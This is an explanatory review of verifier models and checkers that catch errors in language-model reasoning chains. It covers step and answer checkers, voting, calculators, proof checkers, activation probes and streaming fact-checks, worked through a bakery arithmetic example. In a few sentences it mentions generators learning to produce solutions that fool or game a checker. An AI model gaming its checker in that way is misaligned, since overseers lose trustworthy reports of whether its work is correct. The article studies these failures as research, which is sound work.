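# Verifier models and independent checkers for catching reasoning errors early

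## What a reasoning chain is and what a checker does

When a problem takes several steps, current large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually write out the steps before answering. A mistake in one step can lead to errors in everything the model writes after it. Researchers have built tools to catch these mistakes, and some work while the model is still writing. The tools include second models that grade each step, calculators, proof checkers, and procedures that compare several attempts at the same problem. Most papers call these tools "verifiers"; "checker" means the same thing.

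### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, often a whole word, sometimes part of a word or a single character. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the size of a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in that vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. (Some newer methods, such as the one in *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (2025), predict several tokens in one run.)

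Most systems pick each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns, so two runs on the same question can take different routes. A model that has just written "144 − 89 =" may put nearly all its probability on 55 and still occasionally write 65. A setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer or more common. If the software always takes the most probable token, the same question always yields the same text.

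Each sampled token becomes part of the input. In the notation of *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026), the model computes $p(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})$, the probability of the next token $y_t$ given the prompt $x$ and every token generated so far. This expression doesn't distinguish correct tokens from incorrect ones, so a wrong figure conditions the next token just as a right one would. The model can write a correction later, but the basic loop only adds text, so the error stays in the input.

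A reasoning chain is the series of steps a model writes to get from a question to an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the more common name, "chain of thought", and calls systems trained to write such chains "reasoning systems". It gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it drowns. A system without a chain immediately answers "sugar cube" and then justifies that answer line by line. A reasoning system first works through the clues, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean.

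What counts as one step is a matter of convention. In a school problem it is usually a line of arithmetic. For much longer chains, He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, cut the text at every blank line and then had a model group the pieces into sections, each covering one sub-task. Since a step is only a run of tokens, the same conditioning applies to steps. For a question $q$ and steps $s_1$ to $s_n$,

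$$P(s_1,\ldots,s_n \mid q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(s_i \mid q, s_1,\ldots,s_{i-1}).$$

Each factor is conditioned on all the earlier steps. If the second step is wrong, the model samples the third from a distribution conditioned on that mistake.

### A worked example

A bakery bakes 6 trays of 24 rolls. In the morning it sells 89 rolls at 1 euro each. In the afternoon it sells the rest in bags of 5 at 3 euros a bag. How much money does the bakery take in that day?

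The right answer is 122 euros. Problems like this fill GSM8K, a popular test set of grade-school mathematics, and *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) gives their usual length as two to eight steps. Suppose a model writes this chain:

| Step | What the model writes | Correct figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 24 = 144 rolls baked | 144 | correct |
| 2 | 144 − 89 = 65 rolls left for bags | 55 | first error |
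| 3 | 65 ÷ 5 = 13 bags | 11 | inherits the error |
| 4 | 13 × 3 = 39 euros in the afternoon | 33 | inherits the error |
| 5 | 89 × 1 = 89 euros in the morning | 89 | correct |
| 6 | 89 + 39 = 128 euros in the day | 122 | inherits the error |

The first error is the earliest wrong step in a chain. Here it is step 2, where the model borrowed from the tens digit but did not reduce it. Real chains contain the same mistake. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a user who traced an error back through a 97-step chain to a calculation where the model said it would borrow from the thousands digit but left that digit unchanged.

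Steps 3, 4 and 6 are harder to classify because each does correct arithmetic on a wrong figure (65 divided by 5 really is 13). *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) links each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps sufficient to verify it. Step 3 has one premise, step 2, and step 6 has two, steps 4 and 5. The paper calls a step that is wrong in itself a "native error", and one that is valid in itself but rests on at least one wrong premise an "accumulation error". By this rule, step 2 is the only native error in the bakery chain, and step 5 is correct because it uses only figures from the question. Earlier work mostly discarded every step after the first mistake, which would throw out step 5 as well.

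### Four ways to check it

The generator is the model that writes the chain. A checker is anything that evaluates the generator's work, whether a model, a program or a proof checker. At least four kinds of check could keep the figure of 128 euros from reaching the user.

A second model, called a step checker, could read the question and the first two steps, then return a verdict on step 2 or a score, such as a number between 0 and 1. A step checker judges each step given the steps before it. Developers usually train step checkers on chains whose individual steps are labeled, and papers call a checker trained this way a process reward model, or PRM. If the step checker rejects step 2, the system can delete that step and have the generator rewrite it before moving on to step 3. But this sort of step checker is usually another language model, so its verdict can be wrong and it may accept 65.

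A calculator could recompute the same step, using a short program that picks out the expression 144 − 89, evaluates it, gets 55 and reports the mismatch. This is an external check, which relies on something other than a model's judgement, such as a source document, a calculation, executed code or a formal proof. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, ranks a step confirmed by running code above a step scored by a trained model, and treats the model's score as a proxy. The calculator is reliable for confirming that an expression equals a number, but it can't check whether the generator should have written that expression.

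Another option is to have the generator try the whole problem five times and keep the most common answer. If the answers are 122, 122, 128, 122 and 33, the system keeps 122. This is voting, which papers call self-consistency when it compares whole chains. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it works because a complex problem typically has several routes to the correct answer. Voting needs no answer key or second model, but it does need randomness. If the generator always took the most probable token, all five attempts would be identical and would repeat the same mistake. Voting also doesn't show where the error is unless the system votes on single steps. For example, five versions of step 2 might give 55 four times and 65 once.

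An answer checker judges only the finished solution; papers call the trained kind an outcome reward model, or ORM. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) divides the whole field by whether a verifier judges steps or outcomes. Where an answer key exists, as in tests and much of training, a program can compare the chain's answer, 128, with the correct one, 122. Without a key, a model has to read the solution and estimate whether the answer is right. Either way, the verdict comes after all six steps, and a bare rejection does not show that the error is in step 2. An answer checker can also pass a bad chain. If the generator had later written 65 ÷ 5 = 11, its two errors would have cancelled and the chain would have ended on 122.

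### Four kinds of error

The bakery slip is easy to check with a calculator, but other errors need other checks. Researchers have classified reasoning errors in many ways. For example, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) distinguish 21 classes in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, and He and colleagues distinguish 23. Most classifications include four broad kinds of error.

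| Kind of error | What it could look like in the bakery problem | External check that could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The question gives the baking as 12 dozen rolls, and the chain takes a dozen to be 10 | A dictionary or other source |
| Calculation | 144 − 89 = 65 | A calculator or executed code |
| Logic | 144 + 89 = 233 rolls left for bags | A proof checker, after translation into formal language |
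| Misreading the question | The chain stops at 33 euros, the takings of the afternoon alone | None that works without a fresh reading of the question |

Papers classify some errors differently. Yoshida and colleagues count the use of a theorem whose conditions do not hold as an error of logic, while He and colleagues count misapplied theorems as errors of knowledge. Some errors fit none of the four kinds, such as a transcription mistake, where a chain derives the right result but gives a different one as its final answer.

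Checking a fact against a source is only as reliable as the source. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. A check against that passage would accept an answer that copies the name, even though someone else holds the office today.

A calculator cannot catch an error of logic when the arithmetic is correct, as in 144 + 89 = 233. *SymStep* (2026) raises the same objection to methods that hand the arithmetic to Python code, which makes the calculations reliable but leaves the deductions between them unchecked. A proof checker such as Lean can test deductions, but only after a person or model has translated the problem into its formal language. If the translation misstates the problem, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

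Misreading the question is hard to catch for a different reason, which is that every line of the response may be correct. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) gives the example of a question that asks for a perimeter and a response that computes an area. Similarly, a chain that works out the afternoon's 33 euros and stops there contains no false step for a step checker to reject. To find the error, a checker has to compare the final answer with the question.

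A model that reads both the question and the chain could in principle detect all four kinds of error, which is the main attraction of using models as checkers. Voting can also expose any of the four if the errors differ between attempts. But if the wording of the question leads most attempts to stop at the afternoon, 33 euros wins the vote. Huang writes that agreement among samples from one model "supplies no independent witness".

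### Missed errors and false alarms

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. A missed error is a wrong step or answer that the checker accepts, such as the 65 if the step checker lets it through. A false alarm is a correct step or answer that it rejects, such as 6 × 24 = 144. After a false alarm, the system may discard a good line and use more compute to rewrite it, perhaps with a worse result.

False alarms often have trivial causes. A program that compares answers character by character will reject $1-\sqrt{2}$ when the answer key has $-\sqrt{2}+1$, an example from Yoshida and colleagues. Verifier models sometimes reject a valid proof because it omits a routine step, which *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a set of tests on advanced proofs, classes as over-strict penalization. Missed errors are harder to notice because the checker raises no alarm. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using language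 models in economic theory, warns that a checker's failure to refute a claim does not certify it.

A checker that gives scores needs a cut-off below which a step counts as wrong. He et al., for instance, flag a section when its score falls more than one standard deviation below the average. A stricter cut-off reduces missed errors but adds false alarms. A checker that rejected everything would miss no errors but would also reject every correct step, so neither rate means much without the other.

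Papers on checkers use the standard statistical labels in opposite senses. In *Theorist Toolbox* and *When Verification Fails* (2026), a "positive" is the detection of an error, so a "false positive" is a false alarm and a "false negative" is a missed error. In *AdvancedMathBench*, a "positive" is an acceptance, so a "false positive" is a missed error and a "false negative" is a false alarm. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checker errors in training, also uses "false negative" for the rejection of a correct answer. The meanings of precision and recall, two common measures of accuracy, also depend on which outcome counts as a positive. *When Verification Fails* includes among its false positives the "lucky catch", in which the checker rejects a wrong solution for an irrelevant reason. The rejection is correct, but a generator that acted on the stated reason would repair the wrong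 step.

### Where researchers disagree

Researchers hold four broad views about which of these checks to rely on. Some favour a separate model that judges every step. Others prefer to use sources, calculators and proof checkers as much as possible, because they doubt a model's judgement. A third group relies mainly on comparing several independent chains. A fourth disagrees with the other three and holds that a single chain from a well-trained model is enough, with the model correcting itself as it goes and the chain checked only at the end. The four groups disagree on five questions. Do early errors spoil the rest of a chain, or do generators recover from them? Can checkers find the first error? Do they miss the same errors as the models they check? Does checking during generation achieve more than checking at the end, once the extra computation is counted? What happens when developers train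 a generator against a checker, so that it learns to produce whatever the checker accepts?

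## The case for a separate model that checks each step

Supporters of step checkers argue that even a generator that gets 99% of its steps right has a hundred chances to go wrong in a hundred-step chain, and that one mistake can be enough to ruin the solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) write in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that "a single logical error is enough to derail a much larger solution". If so, a checker should catch a wrong step before the generator builds on it.

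Two further claims support using a second model to catch errors. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) argue in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that judging a solution is generally easier than producing one. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) add in *Verify to Amplify* that a checker's missed errors often do more harm than its false alarms. The generator can try again after a false alarm, but a missed error stays in the chain and later steps may amplify it.

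### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose each of $n$ steps is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, and nothing repairs a wrong step. The chance that the chain contains no error is

$$P(\text{no error}) = (1-e)^n.$$

With 100 steps and an error rate of 1% per step, the probability that a chain contains no errors is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) concludes that, under a constant error rate, the location of the first error follows a geometric distribution. In this example, the first error falls on step $k$ with probability $0.99^{k-1} \times 0.01$, so about 40% of chains contain an error by step 50.

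If a checker catches 80% of errors and the generator repairs each one immediately, the chance that a step leaves an error behind falls from 1% to 0.2%. A 100-step chain then has a probability of $0.998^{100}$, or about 82%, of ending with no errors left in it, more than double the probability without the checker. Longer chains need a better checker to get the same result.

| Steps in the chain | No checker | 80% of errors repaired | 98% of errors repaired |
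|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 82% | 98% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 14% | 82% |

These figures assume independent errors, perfect repair and no false alarms. Errors probably aren't independent, because some problems are hard throughout and others are easy. If half of all problems had a per-step error rate of zero and the other half 2%, the average would still be 1%, but 57% of hundred-step chains would be free of errors without any checker. The same checker would then raise the figure to about 83%, a smaller gain than with independent errors.

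The other two assumptions matter less than one might expect, as long as every retry is a fresh attempt. Suppose the checker also rejects 5% of correct steps, and the generator rewrites each rejected step until one version passes. Each rewrite has the usual 1% chance of being wrong. The whole chain is still correct about 81% of the time, and the generator writes about 106 steps to keep 100. The results are much worse if the generator repeats the same mistake at every retry, or if the checker rejects every correct version of some step.

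The formula also counts any chain with a wrong step as a failure. A later section covers the evidence on how often generators recover from their own errors.

### From answer checkers to step checkers

Early checkers were trained only on whether a solution's final answer was right. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of the language model GPT-3 on GSM8K, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second model to predict the mark. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions per problem and the system returned the one the checker scored highest. This helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. The checker worked better when trained to score the solution after every token rather than once at the end, although the labels still came from final answers. Accuracy rose with more candidates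 up to about 400 per problem and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to the risk of finding wrong solutions that fool the checker.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues tested whether labels on individual steps work better than labels on final answers. Their annotators read 1,560 solutions to GSM8K problems and marked the first major mistake in each. The generator then wrote 96 solutions per test problem, and the system chose an answer by voting or with the help of a checker. The final answer was wrong on 22.3% of problems with voting, 14.8% with an answer checker and 14.1% with a step checker.

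The team also counted how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. This happened in 11.4% of cases with voting, 4.4% with the answer checker and 3.5% with the step checker, and the uncertainty ranges for the two checkers overlap almost entirely. Step labels therefore helped little on these short problems. One reason may be that the answer checker had also learned something about steps, since its predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. In early experiments, the team also used a checker to choose among candidates after each step, which is closer to catching errors early, but final-answer errors rose by one to two percentage points.

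Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, found a clearer advantage on MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. They paid people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and published the labels as PRM800K. They mainly showed annotators solutions that the current step checker rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because each contained at least one error the checker had missed. The finished checker estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution, as in the survival formula but with its own estimates in place of $1-e$.

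The step checker solved 78.2% of 500 test problems by choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions for each. It beat both an answer checker and voting at every number of candidate solutions, and its lead grew with that number. On more than 200 other questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the answer checker and 61.3% for voting.

The two large checkers had trained on different solutions, so the type of label might not explain all of the difference between them. The team therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large step checker, instead of human annotators, labeled the solutions. The small checkers all trained on the same solutions, and only the type of label differed. Those trained on step labels again did better, at every training set size. This is good evidence that step labels make better checkers on hard problems, but weaker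 evidence for early checking, because the system still chose among finished solutions.

Because human labels are expensive, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced them with sampling in *Math-Shepherd*. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a "completer" model finish it eight times, and compared the eight final answers with the answer key. The "hard" label marks the step as good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and the "soft" label records the share that do. They labeled about 440,000 solutions this way without annotators and trained their checkers on the hard labels. With DeepSeek-67B as the generator and 256 candidates per problem, the step checker scored 47.0% on the same 500 MATH problems, compared with 45.3% for an answer checker and 45.4% for voting. Combining the step checker with voting gave 48.1%.

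### What each kind of label measures

These projects all trained models to score steps, but a good score means something different in each. The bakery example from the previous section, where step 2 miscalculates 144 − 89 as 65, shows how much the labels differ.

| Source of the label | What a positive label means | Labels for the bakery chain |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer, copied to every step | The finished chain reached the right answer | All six steps negative, including the two correct ones |
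| First major mistake (Uesato and colleagues) | No major mistake so far | Step 1 positive, steps 2 to 6 negative |
| Human verdict on each step (Lightman and colleagues) | The step is correct and reasonable | Step 1 positive, step 2 negative, no labels after that |
| Sampled continuations (Wang and colleagues) | At least one of eight continuations from here reached the right answer | Step 1 probably positive; the rest depend on whether the completer goes back and corrects the 65 |

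A step can be wrong even if the completer can still reach the right answer from it. The completer may correct 144 − 89 to 55 and finish on 122 euros. If it does so in 10% of continuations, the wrong step has a 57% chance of getting a positive label, because only one of the eight continuations has to succeed. A correct step can also get a negative label. If the problem is so hard that the completer solves it only 5% of the time from a correct step, all eight continuations fail 66% of the time. A stronger completer recovers from more wrong steps, so the label also depends on the completer's ability.

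Wang and colleagues accept that their definition adds noise but report that a checker trained with it is still useful. The chance of reaching the right answer may be close to what one needs for ranking finished solutions, but it is a riskier basis for deciding whether to delete a step. A checker trained this way may let the 65 through because generators often recover from such slips, and the answer will be wrong if the generator doesn't recover.

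Proofs have no final number to compare, so some newer projects take labels from a proof checker. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into the formal language Lean and labels it by whether Lean accepts the translation. A bad translation can cause a sound step to be labeled wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a step relies on the true fact that $x-y$ divides $x^m-y^m$, but it gets a negative label because the translation cites the relevant library result in a form that Lean does not accept.

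Even when the translation is faultless, what counts as an error still has to be decided. The *LeanPRM* labels mark the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a widely used test set in which people have marked the first error in each solution, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. Across three successive snapshots of one training run, the *LeanPRM* checker flagged an earlier step than ProcessBench did in 158, then 236, then 379 solutions. *LeanPRM* attributes most of its shortfall on ProcessBench to this difference in convention, but does not test that explanation.

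A language model can also supply the labels. *PRO-Step* (2026) used one to label the steps of a system that searches documents to answer questions, then had a second, stronger model label a sample of the same steps. The two models agreed almost perfectly on steps that gave an answer (0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), moderately on search queries (0.52), and barely on reasoning steps (0.12). The low agreement on reasoning steps matters because a step checker for reasoning depends on such labels. However, those steps made up only a tenth of the sample, and the criterion for them, whether a passage of thinking added useful new information, is subjective.

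*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a step checker is still a model predicting whether a step is right, however its developers obtained the labels, so it is opaque and open to gaming in ways that a programmed check is not.

### Checkers that write out their reasoning

The step checkers described so far read a solution and return numbers. A generative checker writes out its own reasoning before giving a verdict, so it can redo a calculation or try a counterexample, and a person can read why it rejected a step.

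An ordinary reasoning model can check each step if asked, but *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found the results unreliable. Changing a few words in the instructions could shift accuracy by three or four points. Some models solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution they were given, while others repeated themselves until they ran out of space.

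Their remedy, ThinkPRM, needs little data. They asked a reasoning model to check solutions from PRM800K step by step, and kept a written check only if it was reasonably short and its verdict on every step matched the human label. They stopped after collecting 1,000 checks, which draw on about 8,000 step labels, and fine-tuned several models on them. For comparison, they trained a conventional step checker from the same base model on all 712,000 labels in the PRM800K training set. ThinkPRM beat the conventional checker on ProcessBench by up to 8 points of F1, a score that is high only if a checker both finds errors and accepts correct solutions.

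ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics, but its advantage carried over to other subjects. When the checkers chose among candidate answers, it led the conventional checker by 8 points on graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5 points on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The physics set has only 86 questions, so the 8-point gap amounts to about seven of them. The label counts also need careful interpretation, because the base models could already reason at length and the human labels only selected which of their checks to imitate. Still, when the team ignored individual steps and kept checks whose overall verdict matched the final answer, they got nearly twice as much training data but a substantially worse checker.

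Khalifa and colleagues report several weaknesses in ThinkPRM. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so they are a poor measure of its confidence. After rejecting one step, it is more likely to reject the steps that follow. Writing out a check also takes more computation than returning a number.

Chains from current reasoning models are also hard to check because they are long and full of abandoned attempts. A checker that rejects every wrong line would reject many that the generator later discards. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) address this by having one model condense the chain into the steps that contribute to the answer. The checker then reads the summary and returns the position of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds none, with an explanation.

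Shorter solutions are also easier for people to label. In each round of training, Wu and colleagues ran the current checker several times on each solution and sent experts mainly those on which its verdicts disagreed most. They collected more than 40,000 expert annotations in all. On 2,200 solutions held back for testing, the resulting checker scored an F1 of 83.1 for telling whether a solution contained an error, against 76.3 for Qwen3-Max-Preview, a much larger general model. (How well checkers can locate the error is the subject of a later section.)

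The checker also found errors in existing training data. Wu and colleagues ran it on 674,000 mathematical solutions from a public dataset whose developers had checked only the final answers. It flagged 53,700. Experts reviewed 50 of these and confirmed errors in 44, which suggests that about 7% of the solutions reach an accepted answer through faulty work. In two of the other six, the solution was correct, but a poor summary of it had introduced a gap.

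In OPV's headline result, one generator's accuracy on AIME 2025, a demanding mathematics competition, rose from 55.2% to 73.3% when it wrote 64 solutions per problem and OPV judged each one 64 times. Simple voting over the same solutions accounts for most of that rise, and OPV added only 6.7 points. OPV also can't summarize a chain until it ends, so it can keep a bad solution from reaching the user, but only after the generator may have written thousands of tokens based on a false premise.

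### What a formal model can prove

*Verify to Amplify* proves theorems that support step checking. Its checker takes a question and the first few steps of a chain, and outputs YES if the last of those steps follows from what comes before and NO otherwise. The system runs the checker on step 1, then on steps 1 and 2, and so on through the whole chain. It returns the position of the first NO, or ∞ if there is none.

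Let $y$ be the true position of the first error and $\hat{y}$ the position the checker returns. The paper calls it a soundness mistake when the checker flags an error too late ($\hat{y} > y$) and a completeness mistake when it flags one too early ($\hat{y} < y$). In the bakery chain, $y = 2$, so returning 4 or ∞ is a soundness mistake (a missed error) and returning 1 is a completeness mistake (a false alarm).

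The checker starts with a set of candidate rules for judging steps and must find the one that is perfect. It sees one chain at a time, and after each verdict an expert reveals the true position of the first error. Balcan and colleagues assume nothing about where the chains come from, because they want guarantees that still hold when the generator changes its chains in response to the checker's verdicts.

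If missed errors and false alarms count equally, the checker can learn quickly by following the majority of the remaining candidate rules. Every mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so with 1,024 rules it makes at most 10 mistakes. A checker that must never miss an error can accept a step only if every remaining rule accepts it. In the worst case, each false alarm eliminates just one rule, and the checker makes 1,023 mistakes.

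In that worst case, exactly one chain is bad and each rule marks a different chain as bad. The cautious checker has to reject every new chain, while a checker that may miss one error can accept everything and will be wrong at most once. Allowing one missed error can therefore remove any number of false alarms. The paper defines a quantity that gives, for any allowed number of soundness mistakes (missed errors), the smallest total number of mistakes a deterministic checker can guarantee.

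The second part of the paper uses such a checker to improve a weak generator. Suppose the generator, given a correct chain so far, writes a correct next step with probability at least $\alpha$. Its chance of completing $L$ steps unaided may be as low as $\alpha^L$, which is the survival formula with $\alpha = 1-e$. For $\alpha = 0.5$ and 20 steps, that is less than one in a million. With a checker, the system draws candidates for each step until the checker accepts one, then moves to the next step. If too many candidates fail, it outputs "I don't know". In this example, a system with a perfect checker would draw two candidates per step on average, and with a limit of ten per step it would output "I don't know" on about 2% of problems.

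Balcan and colleagues prove a version of this for learned, imperfect checkers. After enough training, the probability that the system outputs a wrong chain is at most $\varepsilon_s$, which depends on the checker's soundness mistakes and is zero if the checker makes none. Completeness mistakes mainly make the system give up more often. The result also covers a group of generators with different strengths, as long as at each step at least one of them has probability $\alpha$ of continuing correctly.

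Another theorem shows that training a checker on chains that a generator wrote under a perfect checker's supervision can fail. The paper constructs a generator that responds to the wrongful rejection of a correct step by proposing a particular bad step it otherwise almost never writes. A perfect checker never wrongly rejects a step, so the bad step is essentially absent from the training data and the learned checker doesn't learn to reject it. Training the checker on chains that arise from its own verdicts, including its mistakes, solves this problem.

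How well this result applies to real systems depends on its assumptions. One of the candidate rules must be perfect, which nobody can guarantee of a language model. The generator must also be able to continue from every correct prefix it writes, which rules out chains of true but useless steps. Balcan and colleagues therefore say that the result is most relevant where the expert judges progress as well as validity. In terms of the labels above, a good step must be correct, and the answer must still be reachable from it.

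### Reading the generator's activations

A typical step checker has billions of parameters, and running it alongside the generator takes memory and time. A variant that needs less of both uses the generator's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing each token, instead of the text. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network, or probe, on these activations. The probe processes activations from all of the generator's layers for each token in a step, averages the results over the step and outputs a probability that the step is correct. It has fewer than 10 million parameters, while the step checkers in the comparison have 1.5 to 8 billion.

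The main probes learned from about 32,000 reasoning chains on mathematics problems. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, labeled the steps with access to the reference answer. In a second version, the generator labeled its own steps, and the resulting probes did about as well. In *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university where some of the team work, team leader Artem Shelmanov compares the probe to a lie detector that picks up whether the model is hesitating. The comparison suggests that a probe relying on hesitation could miss a mistake the generator makes with full confidence.

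The results are good but uneven. The detection scores in the table run from 0 to 1 and measure how well a checker's ratings separate wrong steps from correct ones. "Other subjects" means planning tasks and general knowledge, which neither the probes nor most of the step checkers were trained on.

| Generator and test | Best probe | Best step checker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, detection in mathematics | 0.498 | 0.514 |
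| Qwen3-8B, detection in other subjects | 0.667 | 0.595 |
| Qwen3-8B, accuracy when choosing each step | 76.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, detection in mathematics | 0.631 | 0.748 |
| Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, detection in other subjects | 0.558 | 0.532 |
| Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, accuracy when choosing among ten answers | 60.6% | 63.0% |

The third row is the most relevant to early checking because the probe selected among partial chains before they were finished. The system kept five partial chains, generated five versions of the next step for each, and continued with the five that the probe scored highest. The results in thinking mode, where the model reasons freely at length, are less favorable to the probe. In the last row, a simple confidence score computed from the generator's own token probabilities also reached 60.6%, without any training.

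Ni and colleagues found that the probe ran 2.6 to 25 times faster than the step checkers. In mathematics, combining the probe's score with a step checker's also detected errors better than either alone, so the two seem to catch partly different errors. The main practical drawback is that each probe works only with the generator it was trained on. Whoever runs the probe also needs access to the generator's internals.

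A related method tries to prevent errors before the generator writes them. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how much the probability of a candidate word falls when they switch off a span of the generator's middle layers. Invented facts produced abnormally large drops more often than other words. They trained a probe to estimate the drop without switching anything off, and used it to penalize suspicious words before the generator chose one. Writing took about 10% longer. With Llama 3.1 as the generator, a standard score for factual accuracy in longer texts rose from 47.1 to 67.2, but the share of exactly matching answers on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, fell from 10.1% to 1.8%. With two other generators, the accuracy score for longer texts rose by less than one point.

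## The case for checking against sources, calculators and proof checkers

The checkers described so far are all language models, or small networks that read a language model's activations, and their verdicts depend on what they learned in training. A checker that learned the wrong date for a battle will accept that date from the generator. Supporters of external checks want evidence from outside the model, such as a document, a calculation, a program that encodes a rule, or a formal proof. Such evidence may avoid errors that the generator and a model checker share, which a later section covers. Huang argues that a second pass over an answer helps to the extent that it has information the first pass lacked.

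A check can be only partly external. If a model compares a sentence with an encyclopedia article, the evidence comes from outside, but the model still decides whether the two agree. If a program calculates 144 − 89 to check an answer of 65, no model decides whether the answer is right. Many of the systems below fall between these two cases, and how far one can trust them depends largely on how much they leave to a model.

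### Checking facts as the generator writes

Early systems checked facts only after the generator had finished. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) searched the web for evidence on a finished text and edited whatever disagreed with that evidence. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), one model drafted an answer, wrote questions to test it, answered them and revised the draft.

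Ko, Baek and Hwang (2025), in *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation*, present Streaming-VR, a method that checks an answer while a model is writing it. Each time the generator finishes a sentence, a checker reads the answer so far and labels the new sentence true or false. If the checker labels it false, another model rewrites it before the process moves to the next sentence, taking into account the earlier sentences and any corrections to them.

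Streaming-VR is a weaker example of an external check than it may seem, because its checker does not look anything up. The checker is a small language model, Mistral 7B, which the team fine-tuned on sentences that GPT-4o had either rephrased or made false. In the "open-book" tests, the generator and the rewriting model both receive five Wikipedia passages, but in the "closed-book" tests there is no source.

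The team tested the method on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, using a score that combines text quality and factual accuracy. With LLaMA-3.1 8B as the generator and GPT-4o rewriting the rejected sentences, the score rose from 28.4 to 32.2 without passages and from 34.1 to 35.4 with them. Rewriting whole answers gave almost the same scores, but sentence-by-sentence repair used about 40% fewer rewritten tokens on average.

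Most of the improvement seems to have come from GPT-4o. When Mistral 7B did the rewriting, the open-book score fell from 34.1 to 33.2. When GPT-4o was also the generator, repair lowered its closed-book score from 35.7 to 32.2, a drop that Ko and colleagues suggest was due to over-correction. They tested finished answers, which they split into sentences and checked in order, so the scores don't show whether repairing a sentence helps the generator write better ones after it, which is the main reason to check early.

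Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, connect the check more closely to documents. They work on multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence. An example would be "Which river flows through the birthplace of the author of *Faust*?" The generator has to answer in small steps, each of which states one relation between two things. Such a statement is called a knowledge-graph triple. A correct chain for this question has three:

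- (*Faust*, written by, Goethe)
- (Goethe, born in, Frankfurt)
- (Frankfurt, lies on, the Main)

After each step, a checker reads the question, the passages and the chain so far. It accepts the step only if the passages explicitly support both names and the relation between them. Suppose the generator writes (Goethe, born in, Weimar), but according to the passages he died there. SAFE classes this as a logical error because both names appear in the passages but the relation is wrong. Its other categories cover steps that loop or don't connect to the chain, names or relations with no support in the passages, and chains of valid steps that end on the wrong answer. When the checker rejects a step, it returns the error category, an explanation and advice on what to write instead. The generator then tries again, up to three times. Without the check, it might have built on the error by naming the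 river in Weimar, the Ilm.

The checker is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B. Kwon and colleagues trained it on about 11,500 examples of valid chains and chains with errors inserted by a larger model. They tested it with five generators on 3,000 questions, each with ten passages, some irrelevant. Average accuracy was 76.7% with no checking, 75.2% when the generator checked its own steps, and 85.6% with SAFE. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three question sets, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 75.6%.

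This is good evidence for checking each step, but it does not isolate the value of outside evidence. The generators had the same passages when they checked themselves and still did worse than with no checking. SAFE added a separate checker trained for the task. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, accuracy was 77.9% when the checker only explained what was wrong and 85.4% when it only advised on what to write. All five generators started between 66% and 81% and finished between 84% and 87%. These results may mean that the checker was supplying part of the answers.

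The gains were smaller with stronger generators. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 85.0% to 88.0% and GPT-5.4 mini from 86.7% to 90.0%. Each model was tested on 300 questions, so these gains amount to nine and ten questions.

### When the source is wrong or missing

Checking an answer against a source can make the answer match a mistake in the source, as the earlier example of the outdated office-holder showed. Gao and colleagues mostly avoid the term "fact-checking" for this reason. Looking for a second source doesn't always help. Huang points out that several retrieved pages may derive from a single article, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

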